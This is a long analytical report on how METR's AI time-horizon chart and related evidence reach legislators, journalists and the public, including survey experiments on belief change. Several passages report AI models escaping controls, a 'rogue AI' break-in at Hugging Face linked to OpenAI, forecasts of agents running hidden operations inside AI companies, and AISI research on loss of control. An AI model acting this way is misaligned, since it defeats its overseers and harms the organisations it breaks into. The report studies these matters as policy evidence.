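Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gave the Senate Banking Committee evidence on AI's economic effects. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) reviewed studies of AI at work. It included no chart of AI ability, and its long-run trends were about adoption. American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam around 1920, and the transition took until the 1940s. Rinehart expected AI's economic benefits to depend on a similarly slow reorganisation of work. A Danish study of 25,000 workers supported him, at least for 2023 and 2024. It found that chatbots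 saved workers 2.8% of their time on average and had no measurable effect on pay or employment.

METR's research did reach the committee through Rinehart's testimony, but the study cited there makes AI look much less impressive. In METR's trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. David Rein, who co-created the time-horizon chart, also co-wrote the study. A senator could learn from METR either that AI's abilities are growing about tenfold a year or that AI slows experts down. Both findings can be right, because the chart measures what AI can do alone on well-specified tasks, while the trial measures how much it helps skilled people with their own projects.

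The trial's age is a bigger problem. It tested tools from early 2025, when the best model's time horizon was about 50 minutes. By the time Rinehart testified, the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Rinehart concluded from the trial that AI "has real limits". A trend chart alongside the trial would have shown senators that the tools it tested were well out of date, but they would have needed a new trial to learn how much newer tools helped.

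Rinehart asked Congress to track "leading indicators" and prepare for several possible futures, which is roughly what trend charts are for. But he wanted data on how ideas move from research into companies and how workers acquire skills. If Congress took his advice, it might end up with new AI trend charts that don't measure what the models can do.

By late summer, incidents had become the usual evidence that AI was growing more dangerous. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, argues that models become better able to break free of their controls as they grow more capable. It supports this claim about a trend with recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A few incidents can't establish a rate of growth or show whether earlier models would have done the same given the chance. But readers can picture an AI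 breaking into a company more easily than they can picture a doubling time.

Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private hour-long briefing on 16 September. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on AI; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who had revised her predictions after seeing METR's data. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the break-in was a main subject, and a pause in AI development was also on the agenda.

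Cotra was the speaker most likely to present a trend, but she had also investigated the break-in. In a post that Platformer quoted, she expected "extremely rapid advances" and thought that within six months, leading agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The briefing was private, so there is no public transcript to show whether she repeated this forecast or showed senators METR's graph. Senators may be more willing to ask basic questions about a chart when nobody is filming, so the most useful discussions could be ones that researchers have little way to study.

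Two weeks later, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at Hawley's public hearing on rogue AI. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". According to METR's *Updates*, he covered the break-in, patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry, and how to anticipate future incidents. Although METR produces the best-known AI trend chart, Painter framed his testimony around events that had already happened, which was sensible because one of them had dominated the hearing.

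Hawley's main question didn't need a forecast either. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he asked why developers shouldn't pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) also reports that liability was central to the discussion. A liability rule applies to harm that has already occurred, however fast AI improves. Trends matter more for rules that have to be ready in advance, such as how often to test new models. They could also have informed the hearing's debate over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, because the risk of a pause depends partly on how many months ahead American companies are.

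### The House of Lords and the "sharp rise"

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* three weeks before the Lords debated the control of advanced AI on 8 January. The House of Lords Library, which prepares background papers for members, cited the report in its briefing for the debate. The briefing quoted AISI's observation that some of the abilities AI would need to evade human control "are improving", but none of the report's growth figures.

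The speakers didn't use the charts either. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, has the full debate. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened the debate, relied on the MI5 warning, a statement about extinction signed by scientists and company heads, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Several speakers thanked or cited ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task). Fairfax thought there might be only five years left to act, and Baroness Cass feared there were fewer. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, said the technology was moving "far faster than anyone has expected". A trend chart could have supported or challenged all three speakers' views about the speed of AI.

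The one reference to AISI's growth findings came on 26 January, in reply to a question from Lord St John of Bletso about what superintelligent AI would mean for the economy and jobs. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said AISI had reported "a sharp rise in AI capabilities" over 18 months, with further growth "almost certain". She then described AISI's research on whether AI could escape human control, but did not address jobs.

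She gave no doubling time and didn't specify which abilities had risen, so peers had little to check. If her source was the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, "almost certain" is also firmer than the report, which AISI asked readers not to treat as a forecast.

The government's policy was the same before and after Lloyd mentioned the sharp rise. On 8 January, Lord Leong had told peers that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning that existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as medicine or finance. Lloyd repeated this on 26 January, a few minutes before she mentioned the rise. She said much the same on 29 January and declined to speculate about new laws.

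Three days is too short for a finding to change the law, but the longer record doesn't show policy following the trend either. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2025, after AISI's measurements had been rising for over two years, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, saw a need for some legislation but was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". AISI's results evidently didn't overcome whatever was holding back the bill, though they may have influenced ministers in other ways, for instance by persuading them to keep funding AISI.

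Lloyd cited the rise as a reason for confidence in the existing arrangements, saying that AI was advancing quickly and AISI was studying the implications. A peer who wanted a ban could have used the same sentence to argue that studying them wasn't enough, but nobody did, even though there was a debate on that question three days later.

In that debate, on an international moratorium, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted the same AISI report's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case, but none of its trend figures (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, most AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Others pointed to reports of AI carrying out most of a cyberattack, and to treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer as precedents for a ban. Opponents argued that a ban would be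 unenforceable or would let North Korea get ahead.

Lord Tarassenko came closest to offering a measure of progress, using a five-level scale from Google DeepMind. He put general-purpose AI at the lowest level, "emerging", and expected the next generation of models to reach level two. Lord Patel thought superintelligence was a long way off, while Lord Clement-Jones referred to experts who expected it in five to ten years. Lloyd, who replied for the government and declined to announce a law, said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or 20 years. That uncertainty suited her position better than the "almost certain" growth she had described three days earlier. The two statements are compatible, since someone can be confident that AI will improve but unsure where the improvement will lead.

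Campaigners had a practical reason to leave the charts out. Speakers had about four minutes each, and they could quote a Nobel laureate's warning about superintelligence in one sentence. Arguing from AISI's hour-long hacking tasks to superintelligence takes several steps, and a sceptical peer could dispute each of them.

### What a count of transcripts would need

To study this systematically, researchers would list every AI hearing and debate in a legislature over a fixed period, then read all of them or a random sample. If trend data appeared in about 20% of sessions, they would need to sample roughly 250 to estimate that share to within five percentage points. They would also need to read the written testimony, because that is where Meserole put his scores, and they would still miss private briefings.

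A keyword search would miss too much. Lloyd referred to a "sharp rise" without naming a chart or measure, and transcripts sometimes garble the names speakers do use. In the published transcript of the June hearing, for example, Ramirez refers to "Entropics Methos".

People would therefore have to read the passages and record who introduced each trend, what they used it to argue, what other evidence they offered, and whether a legislator repeated, questioned or disputed it. Two people should do this separately to check that the categories are clear, but their raw rate of agreement would be misleading. Suppose each of them marks 10% of passages as containing trend data. Even if they marked passages at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. If they actually agree on 90%, a standard correction for chance called Cohen's kappa gives

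$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect agreement. That is mediocre, and the researchers would need firmer rules for borderline cases, such as a speaker who calls progress "exponential" without giving a number.

The results should show the share of AI sessions that mention trends rather than the total number, because legislatures hold more AI sessions after an incident. If trends came up in 5 of 50 sessions one year and 10 of 100 the next, the total would double but the share would stay at 10%.

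Even a perfect count would measure only what legislators say in public, which may differ from what they believe. A member who found Meserole convincing might have spent all five minutes on a problem in her district. A minister who cites a sharp rise may be reading a line officials drafted. Transcripts rarely show what speakers believed beforehand.

Legislators sometimes ask experts questions to gather support for a view they already hold. Magaziner told the June hearing that for over a year he had asked every cybersecurity panel whether the government should allow sales of advanced AI chips to China, and that no witness had ever said yes. He already opposed the sales, and each new panel gave him more experts to cite. A count of requests for evidence would show him regularly seeking expert opinion, though he wasn't asking in order to learn.

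## What do news reports keep and leave out?

A voter or legislator who doesn't follow METR's website will usually see its graph in a news article. The journalist has a few hundred words to explain what the vertical axis measures, how often the AI succeeds and how uncertain the newest point is. A reader who misses any of these can easily come to believe something that METR's data don't support.

### Three articles from early 2026

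On 5 February, MIT Technology Review published an explainer by Grace Huckins whose headline called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson repeated the remark before giving his own list of myths about the graph. In *Progress Report December* (2026), METR's staff called Huckins's article "particularly nuanced" and recommended it for explaining what a time horizon is and what people get wrong.

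The headline seems to have spread more widely than the explanation. The New York Times mentioned it in passing two months later. The newsletter Natural 20 said MIT Technology Review had called the chart "misleading", which is a different criticism, since people can misunderstand an accurate graph.

Articles by Sky News and The New York Times kept different caveats. Sky News covered the graph on 25 February, and a radio station's website still carries the article (Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026)). The New York Times profiled METR on 17 April, and a Malaysian newspaper reprinted the profile (The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026)).

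| What a reader needs to know | Sky News | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Software | Programming and AI research, with examples |
| Whose time the hours measure | Not explained | A human expert's |
| Success rate | 50%, with 80% for comparison | "Reliably", with no percentage |
| Error range | Very wide, but no figures | Not mentioned |
| Pace | AI gets "twice as good" every seven months | Task length doubles every seven months, or lately every three to four |

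Sky News was unusually clear about the 50% success rate. Its reporter explained that the models "fail as often as they succeed" at that level, and that a business run by such an AI wouldn't last long. But the article doesn't give any model's time horizon in hours, so a reader would learn that the graph alarmed people in the industry without learning what it showed. Much of the alarm comes from quotations, such as Joel Becker of METR saying he had stopped paying into a pension after he came to understand the trend.

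The article also overcorrects when the reporter writes that progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down". METR's range for the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was wide, but not wide enough to support that claim. A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. From that starting point, METR's long-run trend implied a horizon of about three and a half hours for Opus 4.6, and its faster trend since 2023 implied six or seven. The bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 was about five hours, so progress might have slowed a little from the recent pace but was unlikely to have fallen below the long-run pace.

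The Times explained the human timings well, but it made a serious mistake in using "reliably" for a measure with a 50% success rate. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Someone who read the profile and then saw the 12-hour figure elsewhere would overestimate what the model could do reliably by a factor of ten. The Times also introduced the measure as a way to learn how long agents "could work before getting stuck", which encourages readers to think the hours are the AI's own working time.

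The profile did include criticism from Nathan Witkin, who called METR's evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". This gives readers a reason to doubt the graph, but they can't work out from it whether the newest estimate might be off by 10% or by a factor of five.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, thinks publicity removes the caveats. These articles only partly support his view, because each kept some caveats that the other dropped. His view fits the newsletter Natural 20 better. Its writer described 14.5 hours as labour "replaced in a single AI session" and treated the top of the error range, 98 hours, as further cause for alarm. The writer also credited METR with a forecast that AI could automate 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. That forecast comes from a simple model that Kwa described in METR's *Notes*, a series that METR labels as rough updates and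 speculation.

### What METR concedes, and what it defends

Two weeks before the MIT Technology Review article, Kwa listed his own caveats in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026). He complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

Kwa's best example of false precision is METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best, though news stories about records depend on such comparisons.

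The restriction to software matters even more for conclusions about jobs. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar time horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must look at a screen and operate a computer. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on those tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

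METR's human times come from people it compares to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. A task that takes them two hours might take much less time for a programmer who works on that code every day. So a reader who imagines what an experienced colleague gets done in two hours is imagining more work than METR measured.

Critics have objected to the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, counted just 14 tasks in the original set that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. With so few, one extra success raises a model's score in that range by seven percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take between two and four hours. Most of those six came from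 cybersecurity contests. Since the topics were public, a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

The post also argued that METR's choice of curve made a finding of steady exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve to the data and still found exponential growth. The employee thought the trend arose because each doubling of task length covers a roughly similar number of tasks and models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. The post's author largely accepted this point about the curve. Kwa agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate the measure.

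Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's o3 completed 66% of METR's tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 75%, while the time horizon tripled. A newspaper could describe the same test results as a modest gain or a dramatic one, depending on which measure it used.

Some steps on METR's time scale may also be harder for AI than others of the same size. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and so cover the same distance on METR's graph.

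In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected to contrived tasks and to human testers who were a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR has admitted that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its figures for how long they take people are probably too high. But if those figures were all too high by the same factor, correcting them would shrink every model's horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. This is why Kwa defends the slope of the trend much more firmly than any single point on it.

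Later work mostly supports him. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would distort the slope if it varied with task length, as it would if METR hired stronger people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar worry that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

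METR responded to the shortage by adding tasks. Its January 2026 revision increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, though only five of them had human timings and the rest used estimates (METR, 2026). With the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so a journalist who compared an old figure with a new one would have reported progress that came partly from the change in tasks.

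Timing people on longer tasks gets expensive. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculated that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and METR would also need to find a programmer willing to take weeks off work.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also covered work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make the software caveat more concrete, and they appear in the summary's headline and first paragraph. However, the summary gives the original graph's doubling time as four months instead of seven, so someone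 who relied on it would miss that the estimated pace had increased.

### The figure that METR corrected

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the graph on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it announced that a mistake in its calculation had inflated recent estimates by up to a fifth, and the figure for Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

Alexander Barry explained the mistake in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR (2026). When METR fitted a curve to each model's results, its software applied a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. Opus 4.6 succeeded at many of the longest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate where its success rate dropped to 50%. The flatter curve reached 50% at a longer task. The error had less effect on earlier models, because METR had plenty of tasks that were too hard for them.

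Sky News, which published between the two dates, and the Times had nothing to correct because neither had printed an hours figure for Opus 4.6. Natural 20 had printed 14.5 hours, and it is unclear whether it told its readers about the change. Later writers used the new number. Lee gave 12 hours in April, with a range of 5 to 66, and so did Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Lee's article also quoted Becker, who gave the old figure of 14.5 hours in an interview to make the point that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate to 8 hours or 20.

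The correction from 14.5 hours to 12 was small compared with the range of 5 to 66 hours. It was about a quarter of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time, while the range covers almost four doublings, or about 16 months. Readers who had seen the range had little reason to change their minds in March, but those who had seen only "14.5 hours" would have had a precise belief that was wrong and probably no way of finding out.

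Barry found several other reasonable choices that would have moved the figure further. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, though Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks. Allowing for errors in the human completion times might cut the estimate by 25% to 40%. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this could only improve its record. The curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Most of these alternatives stayed inside METR's published range, which is a good reason to print the range.

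### The trial that pointed the other way

METR's other famous result made AI look weak. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. Outside experts surveyed beforehand had predicted that AI would speed the work up by nearly 40%.

Journalists were keen to report the slowdown found in the trial. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists 13 items of major media coverage. Judging by their links, eight are about the trial, one is about time horizons, and four could be about either or neither. Reuters and US News seem to have run the same story, so the eight items are probably seven separate articles. METR chose the items itself, and they come from the summer in which it published the trial, four months after the graph came out. The list therefore can't show that journalists preferred the slowdown to the graph over a longer period.

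News outlets had good reasons to be keen on the claim that "AI made programmers 19% slower". It is surprising, fits in a headline and doesn't require explaining a success curve. Headlines varied in how far they generalised the finding. Reuters limited it to "some experienced" developers, while the link to Fortune's article contains the words "AI hampers productivity".

The Atlantic applied METR's result even more broadly. In the extract reproduced by Inside View (2025), the writer cautions that no single experiment is the final word, but says many experts consider METR's study the best available and uses it to interpret an economy booming on AI investment. The trial had only 16 participants, a small basis for such a broad reading, and METR had described it as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting.

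In February 2026 METR updated its finding that AI slowed developers down, reporting that newer models were speeding them up. The Times put the speedup at about 20%. METR thought the true figure was probably larger, because some developers didn't want to risk working without AI and had refused to take part or held back tasks they expected it to help with. Others now ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was hard to interpret. METR concluded that its method had become unreliable. This follow-up had been public for more than three months when Rinehart described the original slowdown to senators in June.

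METR also had an AI agent attempt some of the trial's tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. METR later found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Meserole had cited to Congress. Software also scores the tasks behind the graph, so this difference between test results and human review helps explain how the graph could rise while AI was slowing experts down.

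By November 2026 METR's evidence pointed firmly towards acceleration, and writers again differed in what they kept. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) said directly under its headline that AI had probably driven much of the gain, but that METR had no decisive evidence of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave the error range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, but still warned that a naive extrapolation left less than a year before AI could fully take over its own improvement.

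### Who is the graph for?

The press may matter less than it seems, because the people most affected by the graph are specialists who don't need a newspaper to explain it. The Times described AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers as obsessed with the graph. It reported that AI companies compete over their time horizons, that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the graph is holding up the global stock market. Sky News also wrote that markets move on small changes in AI assessments. Governments have put the trend in official reports. Unlike most of the public, all these groups make decisions that depend on how fast AI improves.

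There is little evidence that the graph influenced investors, though. Neither article identifies an investment that someone made because of it. *How to game the METR plot* is more candid about this gap. Its author suspected, from anecdotes, that the graph had influenced large investments, but added, "I've not been in any boardrooms." The Times noted that some people study the graph to confirm what they already believe, an example of Weiss's symbolic use. Investors who have already put billions into data centres have a reason to welcome evidence that AI is improving quickly.

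METR usually takes at least one or two weeks to test a model, so investors have often had time to react to the model itself before its point appears on the graph. If AI shares moved unusually in the hours after METR posted a surprising result, that would be decent evidence that investors had learned something from the graph. The correction of 3 March is an even cleaner case, because the model's result fell by 17% while the model stayed the same. However, a single day's share prices are noisy, and the effect of such a small correction might not show up even if investors were watching closely.

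The Times claimed that no other data on AI had "captured the public's attention quite like" METR's chart, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told the paper that METR's results had reached "broader audiences". Neither gave audience figures. A better check than page views would be to ask readers how often a model with a 12-hour time horizon succeeds at a task that takes a person 12 hours. People who had read the Sky News report should do fairly well, but those who had read the Times report might answer "nearly always", which would make them more mistaken about AI than people who had never heard of the chart and said they didn't know.

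## Does information about AI progress change what the public believes?

No published experiment appears to have compared the beliefs of members of the public who were shown a real AI trend chart with those of a control group. Researchers have tested other kinds of information, including forecasts of when AI will replace workers, news headlines, political statements and short videos. The results suggest that a few minutes of reading can make people slightly more worried about AI, but a forecast of fast progress worries them no more than a forecast of slow progress.

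### Warning people that AI will take their jobs

The closest test of whether the speed of AI progress matters to people comes from the political scientists Anil Menon, of UC Merced, and Baobao Zhang, of Syracuse University. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts were predicting "transformative AI", which could replace workers in jobs from software engineer and legal clerk to teacher and nurse. The predicted arrival date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group got no date.

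According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), all participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies.

Forecasts that AI would replace workers sooner generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss, according to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). But when Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, these people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. The most likely explanation is that reading about AI replacing workers made people a little more worried, whatever date the forecast gave.

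Of the three groups, only the one that read the date 2060 was significantly more worried than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found disruption in 2060 more credible than imminent disruption. If so, a steep chart might fail to alarm the public. But the result is weak evidence for this, because one group's difference from the control group can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two groups barely differ from each other.

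The forecasts also had little effect on when people expected job losses. Those who had read one predicted automation somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang considered the change too small to be meaningful. The learning rate was low, meaning that people closed very little of the gap between their own date and the experts'. They may still have believed the forecast, since someone could accept that AI will be able to do her job in 2026 but expect her employer to take ten years to replace her.

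Shorter timelines didn't measurably change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, and neither did the three forecasts combined.

The study could easily have missed a modest effect on policy, however. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question where about half of people answer yes, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is

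$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{610} + \frac{0.5^2}{610}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which here means 8 points. Combining the three forecast groups lowers this to about 6.5 points. A forecast that persuaded one person in 25 to support retraining would probably have gone unnoticed.

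Menon and Zhang tested the effect of stated forecasts a year before METR published its time-horizon graph. A chart might make an early forecast date more believable because it shows the measurements behind the claim, but most trend charts leave readers to work out the date themselves.

### Do people extend the line?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, about METR's time-horizon measure. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median member of the public expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5.

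The groups disagreed much more about when a model would reach 8 hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. One implies a doubling from 1.5 hours to 3 in about eight months. At that pace, the 1.4 doublings from 3 hours to 8 would take about another year, so a model would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027. The public's other answer put that date ten years later. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, but a much smaller one, since the same calculation for them gives the autumn of 2027.

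Some respondents may have had good reasons to expect progress to stall, and the two median answers may have come from different people. Still, a ten-year gap suggests that many people answered the second question without extending the growth they had just predicted in the first. The predicted growth was also too slow. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so AI had already reached the level the public forecast for the end of the year.

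The institute didn't randomise what people saw, so its survey can't show whether METR's figures changed anyone's mind. It does suggest that people who know the latest figure may still not realise how large it would become if it kept doubling at a steady rate. A chart could make that easier to see.

### When people already expect the worst

Whether information about AI progress makes people more alarmed, as campaigners who publicise it often assume, depends on what they already believed. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. When the researchers gave a random group scientific information about the likely effects on jobs, concern fell, and how people responded depended on their earlier beliefs about the future of work. The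 first version of the study came out in July 2022, before ChatGPT, so the scientific evidence might be less reassuring now.

Managers reacted in the opposite direction, probably because they started out more optimistic. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) describes a November 2025 experiment in which about 2,000 British and American managers each watched one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI makes workers more productive, another evidence that it displaces them, and the control gave generic facts about AI companies. Before watching, more than half of the managers expected AI to help workers do their jobs, and only 13% expected it to displace them.

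The displacement video reduced managers' willingness to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average. The video also made them 0.2 standard deviations less inclined to hire, so they weren't simply choosing people over machines. These are large effects for a short video, though the managers reported their intentions within minutes of watching it and may not have acted on them.

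The productivity video had no significant effect on average, most likely because managers already believed its message. Over 70% felt positive about AI before they watched. The video did make some managers more eager to argue for AI, mainly those whose teams rarely used it. The learning-rate formula predicts this pattern, because evidence doesn't change the beliefs of people who already agree with it.

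In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. People who began with a positive view of the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and people with a negative view reacted more to the optimistic one, so the statements brought the two sides closer together.

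The public's starting beliefs in that study were pessimistic and often wrong. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24% correctly chose prediction over a fixed set of rules or a copy of the human brain. Most people overestimated how many industrial robots their country had, and only about 12% came within five robots per 1,000 workers of the right number.

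A trend chart could therefore lower some people's estimates of what AI can do. Someone who believes that AI can already do any office job would learn from METR's graph that the best models complete week-long technical tasks about half the time. Revising her view downwards would be a correct response to the graph. If an experiment reported only the average change, downward revisions like hers could cancel out other people's upward revisions, and the chart might appear to have no effect.

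### Headlines and arguments about extinction

The largest set of experiments on AI risk used news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies run in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. The control group saw no headlines. The other groups each saw five, with short introductions, about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing similar across these groups.

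Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points and not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran. As a share of each scale's range, the third study's effect was about 6% on the five-point scale and 3% on the ten-point scale. The measured effect of a chart on beliefs will probably also depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

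Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is causing now, such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent evidence that it does. People rated those harms as more likely than extinction regardless of which headlines they had read.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran a more casual survey in 2024, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The group polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave their estimate again.

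In the main round, 65% of people didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each of them had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time, so the survey gives only weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates. The survey also had no group that answered twice without being given an argument, so the average might have risen anyway.

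One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity but really only about how AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it the third most compelling, but it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. So researchers may learn very little about whether a chart changed people's beliefs by asking them if it was convincing.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because campaigners use it so often. Readers were told that experts put a substantial chance, such as 5%, on human extinction. Before reading anything, people had given an average of 24% and a median of 11%. The argument may have failed because people who started with higher estimates than the experts trusted them and lowered their own. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the result could also be due to chance.

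In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. In later rounds, without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The reversal was large and suggests that presenting a chart with caveats could weaken or even reverse its effect, though forty people are too few to settle the matter.

A live event seemed to have a bigger effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and the end (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 people whose two responses they could match, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed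 largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

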